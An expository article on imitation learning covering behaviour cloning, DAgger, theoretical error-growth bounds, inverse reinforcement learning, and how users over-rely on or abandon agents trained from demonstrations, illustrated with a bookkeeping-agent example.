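# Learning AI behaviour from human demonstrations, and why users over-rely on the result or abandon it

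## How systems learn from demonstrations, and what it means to rely on them

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, is a family of methods for training a machine to do a task from records of someone doing it. Engineers use it when a behaviour is easier to show than to specify. For example, most people can steer a car round a bend or answer an awkward email without being able to write down the rule they follow, and a programmer would also struggle to write it. Robot arms, driving software, language models and agents that operate a desktop computer all learn at least partly this way.

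A demonstration is usually a sequence of pairs, each holding a situation and the action the expert took in it. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the common way of collecting them for a robot, in which a person drives the machine with a joystick or keyboard while software logs each situation and action. The expert can also be a hand-written controller, and developers of language models sometimes use the answers of a stronger model. The learner uses these records to build a policy, a rule (now usually a neural network) that maps what the system observes to what it does.

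Eventually the policy has to act in a situation that the demonstrations didn't cover, and it may do something the person didn't want. The person then has to decide, often with little information, whether to accept what it did.

### Behaviour cloning

The most direct method is behaviour cloning: train the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. The software pools the pairs from all the recordings, ignores the order in which they happened, and adjusts the network's parameters, written $\theta$, until its predictions match the record as well as they can. With $M$ recorded pairs of a situation $s_i$ and an action $a_i$, training tries to minimise the loss

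$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} -\ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. If the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, that pair adds about 0.11 to the sum. At 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.1 it adds 2.30. This version suits a choice among separate actions, such as buttons on a screen. For a continuous action, such as a steering angle, Santana uses the squared distance between the expert's action and the predicted one. Either way an optimiser works out which small change to the parameters would lower the loss, makes it, and repeats this over many small batches of pairs.

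Every term in that sum refers to a recorded situation, so two policies that give the same probabilities on all $M$ pairs have the same loss, however differently they behave elsewhere. Which policy training produces depends on the design of the network and the details of the optimiser, and nobody chose those with the demonstrator's wishes in mind. The formula also has no term for consequences, so it penalises a harmless wrong click and a ruinous one equally if the policy gave the right click the same probability.

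Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is the same procedure applied to text. Developers take a model already trained on a vast amount of text, collect prompts with good responses, and train the model to predict the responses. The situation is the prompt plus whatever part of the response already exists, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its negative logarithm is a sum over tokens and the loss above still applies. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) print the algorithm in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* under the heading "SFT (Supervised Fine Tuning) via Behavioral Cloning (BC)". They point out that text is easier in one respect, because the situation after a model writes a token is always the old text plus that token, whereas a robot can issue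 the same command twice and get two different results.

Zeng and colleagues also show that minimising this loss amounts to minimising the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution of responses is from the expert's. An ideal clone therefore repeats the expert's habits, including the bad ones, as often as the expert does. If a clerk picks the wrong code on one form in twenty, for no reason visible on the screen, a perfect clone that samples its actions will also pick the wrong code on one form in twenty.

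*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, says that the model copies the path the expert took without learning why the path was good, and can at best become as good as the demonstrator. That limit doesn't always hold. If a clerk makes a mistake one time in twenty, a model that always takes its most probable action would avoid the mistake and so outperform the clerk. But the limit does seem to hold for mistakes the demonstrator makes consistently.

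The claim that these systems don't learn "why" is more contested. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fine-tuning loss is a special case of a method for recovering rewards from demonstrations, which means that a fine-tuned model contains an implicit score for every token. Li, Vu and colleagues used those scores in a further round of training, and the resulting models did better than the original fine-tuned ones on tests of instruction-following. This is decent evidence that the scores carry useful information. But a score that explains the demonstrations need not be the one the demonstrator had in mind, and every attempt to infer goals from behaviour has this problem.

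### Inferring the goal, or showing an example at run time

Inverse reinforcement learning is the deliberate version of that attempt. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows Ng and Russell's 2000 paper in defining the problem as inferring a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, from expert demonstrations. The attraction is that a system with the reward can plan for high scores in situations that nobody showed it. In a simple version, the engineers assume that the person picks action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(r(s,a)/\beta)$, where $r$ is the unknown reward and a larger $\beta$ means a more erratic person, and they search for the $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. This allows for some noise, which matters because real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes plainly suboptimal. But adding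 ten points to every action available in a situation leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the recorded choices aren't enough to determine the reward without a further assumption.

The third method does not change the model's parameters. Someone records an example, and an already trained model receives it, or a description of it, while doing the next task. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for robots between training, which changes a model's parameters, and storing a record or a skill in memory and reusing it, which does not.

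This method has recently become a consumer product. OpenAI added it to its Codex app on 18 June 2026, according to a blog post, *Record and Replay* (2026). The user performs a workflow on a Mac while Codex watches. Codex then drafts a "skill", a written document covering when to use the workflow, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to verify the result, according to OpenAI's *Record & Replay* page. Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) reported that Anthropic's equivalent was rolling out in July. It works from the user's screen, clicks, typing and voice. Users can read the proposed skill before they save it, according to Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*.

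Older software for programming by demonstration mostly replayed recorded clicks. A model that works from a description can follow it more or less literally, and research systems differ a good deal on this.

- Li, Hultquist and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Agent*, extract step-by-step instructions from a single demonstration and have the agent follow them strictly. It completed 60% of a set of desktop tasks, drawn from the OSWorld benchmark, that all the top-ranked agents had failed.
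- In *UI-Mate* (2026), a second model annotates each recorded step with its intent, and the software cuts the recording into subtasks, each with a test for completion. It withholds the screen coordinates, so the agent has to look at the live screen and can adapt if the layout has changed.
- *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026) aims to carry a demonstration over to new tasks and to screens that the recording never showed.

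Strict copying is safer when the new case resembles the old one. Loose copying copes better with change, but it leaves more of the interpretation to the model.

### Intended, demonstrated and learned behaviour

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper at a small firm records herself filing five invoices for an AI agent to learn from. All are from one stationery supplier, and none is for more than €90. Each time, she opens the invoice, copies the amount into the accounting program, picks the cost code "office supplies" and clicks "approve". The next day the agent receives an invoice for €12,000 from a roofing contractor. The bookkeeper would have coded it as building repairs and sent it to the director, who has to sign for anything above €1,000. She never mentioned this because none of the five invoices called for it.

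Her intended behaviour is what she wanted the agent to do, including with the roofing invoice. The demonstrated behaviour is what the recordings contain. The learned behaviour is what the agent does, again including with the roofing invoice. All three can match on the stationery invoices. But the recordings contain no demonstration for the roofing invoice, so nothing in them ensures that the learned behaviour matches the intended behaviour there.

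Many rules fit the five recordings without error, including "code everything as office supplies and approve it", "approve whatever this supplier sends and ask about the rest", and "approve small amounts and forward large ones". A cloned policy could follow any of these at the same loss. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem with goals, since a wish to clear the inbox and a wish to respect the spending rules both explain the clicks. An already trained model with a written skill has more to draw on, because it was trained on a great deal of text about accounting. It might well infer that €12,000 needs a second signature, but it has no way to infer that the limit is €1,000.

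That ambiguity is one source of error, and there are two others. The bookkeeper may demonstrate badly, for example by picking the wrong code on the third invoice. Santana describes the same problem in robotics, where demonstrators overshoot turns, hesitate and make jerky movements, and a perfect copy reproduces all of these flaws. The learner may also copy imperfectly, because its network is too small or its sensors are noisy. In a long task, such mistakes can lead it into unfamiliar situations where further mistakes become more likely.

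The bookkeeper needs a different check for each problem. She can find her own slips by watching the recording, and imperfect copying by running the agent on the five old invoices again. Neither check resolves the ambiguity, because every candidate rule passes both. Fifty more stationery invoices wouldn't help either. She has to come up with a case herself where the rules give different results.

The companies more or less concede this in their instructions. OpenAI advises users to state their goal and the inputs that might vary before they record, then to add "hidden preferences" such as naming conventions and decision points afterwards. Anthropic recommends talking while recording, since the screen alone doesn't show why a person skips a step or how they choose between two options. The advice is sensible, but it only works for rules that users know they have and remember to mention.

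### Accepting, rejecting and giving up

Suppose the agent shows the bookkeeper what it proposes to do with each invoice and asks her to confirm. A proposal is right if it matches what she intended, so one that faithfully repeats her demonstration can still be wrong. She can accept or reject a proposal whether it is right or wrong, which gives four outcomes.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
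| **System is right** | Appropriate reliance: she confirms a correctly coded stationery invoice | Under-reliance: she overrides a correctly coded invoice |
| **System is wrong** | Over-reliance: she confirms the roof as "office supplies" | Appropriate reliance: she stops the roofing invoice and sends it to the director |

The definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance follow *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on people who take advice from AI systems. The review also cites a more demanding definition of appropriate reliance, which requires the person to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 95% of the time meets the less demanding definition 95% of the time without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. For this reason, most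 of the experiments reviewed ask people for their own answer before showing them the system's.

Abandonment has no cell in the table because it means that the user stops using the system altogether. The nearest established term is "disuse", which Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, use for failures that occur when people reject what automation can do. They call failures from inappropriate reliance "misuse". Abandonment need not be a failure. If the agent misfiles every third invoice, dropping it may be sensible. But unlike a single rejection, abandonment means that the bookkeeper no longer sees any proposals, so she can't find out whether the agent has improved. Lee and See also warn that reliance is a matter of degree. She might keep the agent for stationery and do everything else by hand, which could well be the best policy if the agent has seen only stationery.

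Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain, whereas reliance is what the user does. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway, or report high trust in a system mainly because it agrees with them. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't replace a record of what people accepted. Lee and See argue that trust still guides reliance, especially when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely. Neural networks are a very clear example of such a system.

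This suggests how one flaw in learning could produce both over-reliance and abandonment. A month of correctly filed stationery is good evidence that the agent can file stationery. If the bookkeeper comes to trust the agent as a whole, she will also trust it with the roof, where she has no evidence. When the agent gets the roof wrong, she may stop trusting it with stationery too and switch it off. This explanation is plausible but still only a hypothesis, and testing it takes several kinds of evidence.

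Mathematical results show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how fast copying errors can grow or whether anyone could, in principle, recover a reward from demonstrations. Whether a particular robot meets those assumptions has to be tested. To do this, researchers train systems, change one thing about the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with it. Their findings strictly hold only for the system and task they tried. Studies of people who teach a system and then use it can show whether teachers notice the difference between what they meant to teach and what they demonstrated.

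In experiments on accepting and rejecting, the researchers know which outputs are wrong, so they can fill in all four cells of the table. But these experiments are somewhat artificial. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis review, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers, and about seven used a simulated AI. Records and surveys of products in use cover decisions with real stakes over months or years, which is long enough to show people abandoning a product. But there is often no independent check on which outputs were wrong, and people who use a product by choice may differ from those who don't. Tests of remedies compare systems or users with and without a fix, and can show whether it reduces the errors that the testers thought to include.

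## Mathematical results on how copying errors grow

When a cloned policy runs by itself, its actions affect what it faces next, so a mistake can take it into a situation the demonstrations didn't cover. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, gives the example of a driving video game. A person drives some laps, and software fits a linear rule that predicts the steering angle from the picture on the screen. The rule matches the person's steering well, even on recordings left out of training, but it still drives the car off the road. A small steering error puts the car slightly off-centre, where the picture looks unlike most of the training pictures, and that makes another error more likely.

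Theorists have tried to work out how much copying errors can harm performance, and how that harm grows with the length of the task. Their results range from no growth to exponential growth, depending on their assumptions.

### The quadratic bound

Suppose a task has $T$ steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrong click and 0 for a right one. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total cost of a policy $\pi$ over the task, and let $\pi^*$ be the demonstrator's own policy, which we assume for now always picks the same action in the same situation. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error rate on the demonstrator's situations, meaning the probability that the policy would act differently from the demonstrator at a random step of a random run by the demonstrator. Developers can estimate $\varepsilon$ from recordings kept out of training.

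If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the policy would make $T\varepsilon$ mistakes on average. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a much weaker guarantee:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, works through the proof line by line for students. A slightly simplified version has four steps.

1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the error rate at step $t$ on the demonstrator's situations. These rates average $\varepsilon$ over the $T$ steps, so they add up to $T\varepsilon$.
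2. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it meets the same situations with the same probabilities. The chance that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$.
3. The chance of at least one mistake by step $t$ is then at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$, which is never more than $T\varepsilon$.
4. Before the first mistake the policy costs no more than the demonstrator. After it, the demonstrations give no information about what the policy will do, so the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at every step. The expected extra cost at each step is at most $T\varepsilon$, and over $T$ steps it is at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

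Suppose a task has $T = 100$ steps and a policy agrees with the demonstrator 99.9% of the time, so $\varepsilon = 0.001$. If errors didn't spread, the policy would average 0.1 mistakes per run, whereas the bound allows 10. Sokolov gives a small example that reaches the bound, in which all of the policy's error falls on the first step. The policy gets that step wrong one time in ten, which averages out at 0.001 over the 100 steps, and the wrong choice leads to a state where it gets every remaining step wrong. One run in ten therefore contains 100 mistakes, so the average is 10 per run.

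A less contrived example comes from the computer scientist Matti Kääriäinen. A program has to label a sequence in which the right label never changes, and its only clue is the previous label. During training the previous label is always correct, and the program copies it with probability $1-\varepsilon$. In use, the program has only its own previous label to go on, so after one slip it keeps repeating the wrong label until a second slip happens to put it right. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the expected number of mistakes as

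$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

With the same numbers this comes to about 4.7, or 47 times the figure expected from the error rate alone. If the error rate is the same at every step, the sums in step 3 of the four-step argument add up to $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, which is 5.05. The figure from Kääriäinen's example is slightly lower because a second slip cancels the first.

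The bound describes the worst case, and many tasks are far from it. It is also useless for long tasks. At $T = 1000$ and the same error rate, it allows an extra cost of 1,000, which is the maximum for any policy. Bagnell suggests reading $T$ as how long one mistake can keep causing trouble. If a bookkeeping agent starts every invoice from a clean screen, $T$ is the number of clicks per invoice, however many invoices it files.

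Even so, the bound means that accuracy on held-out demonstrations is not enough to judge how far to trust a cloned policy. In a 100-step task, a policy with 99.9% accuracy on those demonstrations might make a single mistake in one run out of ten, or it might get every step wrong in one run out of ten. Someone has to run the policy to find out which.

### DAgger

The quadratic growth comes from training the policy on one set of situations and using it on another. If every step had its own policy, an engineer could fix this by training them in order, each on the situations that the earlier ones produce. Ross and Bagnell proposed a method of this kind in 2010, but it is impractical for a task with thousands of steps. Ross and colleagues replaced it a year later with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which trains a single policy in repeated rounds:

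1. The expert does the task while software records the situations and actions, and the engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy does the task. In every situation it reaches, the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken, but the machine carries out the policy's action.
3. The engineers add these newly labelled situations to all the earlier data.
4. They train a new policy on the whole collection.
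5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In an optional variation, the expert controls some steps in the early rounds, because the first policies tend to make mistakes that lead to situations later policies will never reach.

The guarantee uses a different error rate, measured on the situations that the policy itself reaches. It also depends on a quantity $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To see how $u$ enters, imagine that the policy acts for some number of steps and then hands over to the expert. Handing over one step later changes one action, and it costs more only if that action is wrong, in which case it adds at most $u$. Going from "the expert does everything" to "the policy does everything" takes $T$ such changes, so

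$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

Ross and colleagues show that after roughly $uT$ rounds, at least one of DAgger's policies satisfies this bound up to an added constant. Here $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected.

Vodrahalli (2017), in *Imitation Learning*, explains $u$ in terms of how quickly the expert could recover from a mistake. A driver can correct a slightly off-centre car within a few steps, so $u$ is small. If the car has gone over a cliff, the expert can't help, so $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound returns to $T^2\varepsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, a $u$ of 3 allows an extra cost of 0.3, and a $u$ of 100 allows 10. The bookkeeper's agent can probably make both kinds of mistake. She can close a wrong menu in one click, but she may not be able to recall a payment.

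Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two games. One was Super Tux Kart, a racing game, in which a person supplied the steering for a kart on a track floating in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled pictures. Ordinary cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were similar and contained few recoveries. Bagnell reports that it failed three or four times per lap. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

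In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from some distance away and its demonstrations never showed how to get out of that position. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those situations and later policies learned to jump. They covered about 3,000 units of stages that were 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

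These experiments are good evidence for the mechanism, since more data of the old kind made no difference and data from the policy's own situations helped a lot. The effect was smaller on a third task, reading handwritten words letter by letter, where DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, the program's earlier output affects only a small part of its input, the guess at the previous letter.

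DAgger has two practical weaknesses. First, its proof requires a learning method whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues obtain this by assuming a strongly convex loss, which suits linear models but not neural networks, although Bagnell reports that the method works remarkably well without this assumption. Second, the expert must keep giving steering commands to a car that does not respond to them. Later versions let the expert take over instead.

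These results also assume a task that can be restarted. Cohen (2021) considers an environment that never resets, where one bad event during training can affect everything afterwards. His imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator, who must therefore stay available. He proves that events unlikely under the demonstrator have a bounded probability under the imitator.

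### When cloning is enough

For more than a decade the usual conclusion was that plain cloning scales badly and that interactive methods such as DAgger fix it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is too pessimistic about cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is also the standard loss for language models. They make these assumptions:

- The policy class, meaning the set of all policies that training could produce, contains the demonstrator's policy.
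- The policy shares its parameters across steps, as a single neural network does when it handles the whole task.
- The demonstrator is deterministic.

With $n$ recorded runs, a class of $|\Pi|$ policies and a maximum total cost of $R$ per run, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

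If the loss at each step can be as high as 1, then $R = T$ and the gap grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. If only the final result counts, such as whether the invoice ended up in the right place, then $R = 1$ and the gap does not depend on the length of the task.

The Ross and Bagnell bound still holds. Its proof takes the error rate per step as given and multiplies it by $T$ to get the chance of at least one mistake in a run. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly. The logarithmic loss, added up over a run, is the negative logarithm of the probability of all the demonstrator's actions in that run, so minimising it fits whole runs and not just separate steps. They then use the fact that a run by the policy and a run by the demonstrator are identical up to the first disagreement, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. A bound on that chance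 in the demonstrator's runs therefore also applies to the policy's own runs.

Suppose there are enough recordings to keep the chance of any mistake in a 100-step run at or below 0.1. The extra cost is then at most 10, as before. If the task becomes twice as long and the number of recordings stays the same, the limit on that chance is still 0.1, so the extra cost is at most 20. Assuming that the error rate per step stayed at 0.001 would have given 40.

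DAgger also looks less necessary in this setting. Foster and colleagues construct tasks where mistakes are easy to correct, yet no method, interactive or not, can do better than order $T/n$. Interaction can still help in the rare systems that use a separate policy for each step, because $\ln|\Pi|$ then grows with $T$ and cloning's error is again quadratic in $T$.

They tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, varying the length of the task. As tasks got longer, the gap between expert and clone, scaled for length, didn't grow for the robot and shrank slightly for the game. In a simplified test on generating text, the results were mostly independent of length but less clear-cut. The experts in the robot and game tests were trained with reinforcement learning, and a neural network can presumably represent such a policy far better than it can represent a person.

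These assumptions are demanding for human demonstrators, who don't always do the same thing in the same situation. Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert varies and every step carries a loss, the number of recordings needed can again grow with $T^2$, though fewer are needed if the variation makes little difference to the outcome. Bagnell had already written in 2015 that assuming the policy class contains the right answer is generally far too strict.

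### When the model can't match the demonstrator

Foster and Block returned to that assumption with three co-authors in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025), which studies what happens when no policy in the class exactly matches the demonstrator's. This can happen because the network is too small, as when developers train a small language model on the output of a large one, or because the demonstrator knows something that the policy can't observe. For example, if the bookkeeper chose a cost code because of a phone call that morning, a policy that sees only the screen can't reliably reproduce her choice.

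They measure how far a model's distribution over whole responses, $P$, is from the demonstrator's, $Q$, with the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D^2(P,Q) = \sum_x \left(\sqrt{P(x)} - \sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2,$$

which is 0 when the two are identical. If the best model in the class is at distance $d$, one would hope that training finds a model at a distance close to $d$. Rohatgi and colleagues show that training with the logarithmic loss can instead end up at a distance of order $dT$, until it reaches a ceiling of order 1. More data doesn't help.

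A made-up example shows how this can happen. A demonstrator writes responses of 500 tokens, and training selects whichever of two models has the lower loss. Model A reproduces the demonstrator exactly on 999 prompts out of 1,000, but on the remaining one it gives each of the demonstrator's tokens a probability of only 1%. Model B gives every correct token a probability of 99.6% on every prompt. Averaged over prompts, A has a loss of $0.001 \times 500 \times \ln 100$, or about 2.3, and B has a loss of about 2.0, so B is selected. But B gets a whole response right only 13% of the time, compared with 99.9% for A. With 50-token responses, B would get 82% right. Both losses are proportional to length, so B has the lower loss at every length, even though the gap between the shares of responses A and B get right widens as responses get longer.

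Rohatgi and colleagues prove that there are limits to how much a better loss can help. Training on any objective that adds up a separate loss for each step can produce a model that is worse than the best available one by a factor of order $T$. This includes the objectives used in interactive methods such as DAgger. A different statistical method keeps the factor constant, so the recordings do contain enough information, but it requires an optimisation that is impractical at scale. For a simplified class of language models, they show that no efficient algorithm can do much better in general, given a standard assumption from cryptography. For vocabularies of two tokens, extra computation can reduce the factor from $T$ to about $T/K$ for any fixed $K$.

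These are also worst-case results, so they don't imply that any particular language model behaves like B. But they make it hard to argue that the logarithmic loss has solved the problem for real demonstrators.

### Continuous actions and action chunking

Counting disagreements with the demonstrator works for actions such as clicks, which are either right or wrong. A steering angle or a motor command is practically always off by some small amount, so the chance of at least one disagreement in a run is close to 1 however good the policy is. Counting disagreements therefore can't distinguish good policies from bad ones, and the analysis has to consider how large the errors are and whether they grow.

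A robot gripper might start 1 mm away from where the demonstrator would have put it. If this deviation shrinks by 10% at every step, it soon becomes negligible, and even a new 1 mm error at every step adds up to no more than 10 mm. If the deviation instead grows by 10% at every step, it reaches almost 14 metres after 100 steps, although in practice the gripper would hit something before then.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the second case can arise even when the machine is stable. In their setting, the machine settles down after a disturbance, whether left alone or controlled by the demonstrator, and both the machine and the demonstrator respond smoothly. The learner gets recordings but doesn't know how the machine works. For some tasks of this kind, if the learned policy is also smooth and any randomness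 in it is the same in every situation, its error in use is exponentially larger in $T$ than the error achievable on the demonstrator's situations. This holds for any training method, including inverse reinforcement learning from the recordings alone.

The proof involves two possible machines, each with its own demonstrator, and the recordings aren't enough to tell which one the learner has. Each demonstrator's corrections keep that demonstrator's machine steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe on both machines but wouldn't match the demonstrations. So any simple policy that copies the demonstrations well will destabilise one of the two machines, and on that machine small errors grow exponentially.

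Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this type. Plain cloning did badly over time, and the better methods they tried also did badly, though less so. Sending no commands, or random ones, led to larger errors at first but eventually to smaller errors than any learned policy, because the system settled by itself.

They also found ways around the result. One is action chunking, in which the policy observes the situation, chooses several actions, and observes again only after carrying them all out. Another is a diffusion policy, which produces an action by refining random noise, so its randomness can vary with the situation. In the simulation, a diffusion policy did better than plain cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Robotics engineers already used both techniques, mostly for other reasons.

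Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, worked out why chunking helps. They call a machine stable if two runs with different starting points and different commands stay close in the following sense:

$$\|x_t - x_t'\| \le C\rho^{\,t-1}\|x_1 - x_1'\| + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\|u_k - u_k'\|.$$

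Here $x_t$ and $x_t'$ are the positions in the two runs, $u_k$ and $u_k'$ are the commands, $C$ is at least 1 and $\rho$ is below 1. The effect of any difference fades over time, but $C$ allows it to grow first. If $C = 5$ and $\rho = 0.8$, an initial deviation can be up to four times its original size after one step, but at most 0.54 times after ten. A policy that reacts at every step can respond to the temporary growth and make it worse, whereas one that commits to ten actions at a time gives the machine time to settle before the policy next observes its position.

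This only works if the machine is stable without feedback. Many robot arms roughly meet that condition, because the policy only sets where the hand should go and a fast low-level controller moves it there. A competing explanation is that chunking helps when a single observation leaves out something important. Zhang and colleagues found benefits even when the policy observed everything, so missing information can't fully explain why chunking helps.

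If the machine is unstable by itself, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method can reliably keep errors from growing exponentially when it learns from ordinary demonstrations. Plain cloning is enough, however, if the demonstrations are spread widely around the usual path and the demonstrator's control keeps the machine steady. Such data can be collected by adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions as the machine carries them out, so that the recordings include corrections. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can prevent the exponential growth without repeated rounds of expert feedback. Adding noise did about as well as more elaborate interactive methods on a simulated running robot, and was more reliable than DAgger on a simulated humanoid. Very polished demonstrations may therefore be worse for training than slightly disturbed ones. The expert in the Mario experiment, for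 example, played too well to show how to get unstuck.

### Why the results don't contradict each other

It may seem odd that the same procedure can have errors that grow linearly, quadratically or exponentially. But the theorems hold different things fixed.

| Result | What it takes as given | How the error can grow with $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | An error rate on the demonstrator's situations | Extra cost up to $T^2\varepsilon$ |
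| Ross and colleagues (DAgger) | An error rate on the policy's own situations, and an expert who can recover at cost $u$ | Extra cost up to about $uT\varepsilon$ |
| Foster and colleagues | A number of recordings, a deterministic demonstrator inside the policy class, shared parameters | Extra cost up to order $T$, or constant if only the result counts |
| Rohatgi and colleagues | A demonstrator outside the policy class, even with unlimited recordings | Distance up to order $T$ times that of the best model |
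| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, a smooth and simple policy, narrowly spread recordings | Size of the deviation up to exponential in $T$ |

The exponential result is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's upper bound of $T^2\varepsilon$, though the two appear to conflict. With continuous actions, the policy nearly always differs from the demonstrator by some tiny amount, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound holds but is uninformative. Simchowitz and colleagues instead compare the size of the deviation in use with its size in training. It can grow from a millimetre to a metre without exceeding any limit on the number of wrong steps.

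Which result applies depends on the system. A language model chooses among separate tokens and uses the same parameters for each one, so it fits the setting studied by Foster and colleagues. But it is unlikely to match the people who wrote its training text exactly, so the result from Rohatgi and colleagues is also relevant. A robot arm has continuous actions. An agent that operates a desktop mostly makes separate choices, and its main difficulty is probably that the person at the keyboard varies and knows things that aren't on the screen. The theorems can't settle how often errors of this kind cause a robot to fail; that requires experiments.

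### What the bounds measure

All these results compare the policy with the demonstrator. The Ross and Bagnell bound holds for any cost in $J$ that the bookkeeper cares about, including the number of miscoded invoices. But the right-hand side starts with $J(\pi^*)$, her own score, so if she miscodes three invoices in a hundred, the bound is at least three in a hundred. Foster and colleagues explicitly allow their expert to be any policy, good or bad.

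The bounds also cover only tasks like those she recorded. A policy can therefore have an error rate of zero on her stationery invoices and still approve the €12,000 roofing invoice. A better loss function or longer chunks of actions wouldn't change that. DAgger might, but only if a roofing invoice arrives while she is still there to label it.

Some theory uses a different standard. Joshi, Li and colleagues, in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study questions with several correct answers and count any of them as a success, even if the demonstrator gave another one. They still assume that the demonstrator's answers are correct. Bagnell describes a variant of DAgger in which the expert rates how hard it would be to recover from each possible action, instead of just labelling the preferred one, so that the policy can learn to avoid crashes as well as to steer like the teacher.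 This requires someone who can give those ratings. When teachers can't explain what they are trying to achieve, the learner has to infer it from what they do.

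## Mathematical results on inferring what a demonstrator wants

If inverse reinforcement learning recovered the bookkeeper's goal, her agent could handle the roofing invoice without repeating her mistakes. This only works if her clicks reveal the goal, and theorists have found several reasons why they may not.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

The usual mathematical setting has a set of situations (called states), a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each step, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average, and an optimal policy has the highest value.

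Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assumed that the demonstrator's policy is optimal and described every reward for which this is true. In the simplest case the reward depends only on the state, so $R$ is a list with one number per state. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of probabilities for the next state when the demonstrator acts, and $P_a$ the same table when someone takes action $a$ instead. The value of each state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, which gives $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. The policy is optimal if no other action leads to better states on average, a condition that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives for students. Together these give

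$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Setting $R = 0$ everywhere satisfies this for any policy. If the bookkeeper cares about nothing, everything she could do is equally good, including what she did. There are usually many other solutions. Any solution multiplied by a positive number is also a solution, and so is the sum of any two.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the demonstrator's policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. They also added a penalty that pushes the reward towards zero in all but a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. These rules exclude an all-zero reward, but they are only rules of thumb, and a person's real goal needn't be the one with the widest margin.

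Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is better. Nor does a trick called potential shaping, which assigns any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run, nearly all of these additions cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

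Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies identically only if they differ by positive scaling, potential shaping, and changes that average out over the possible next states. Potential shaping changes the total reward of every policy that starts in the same state by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

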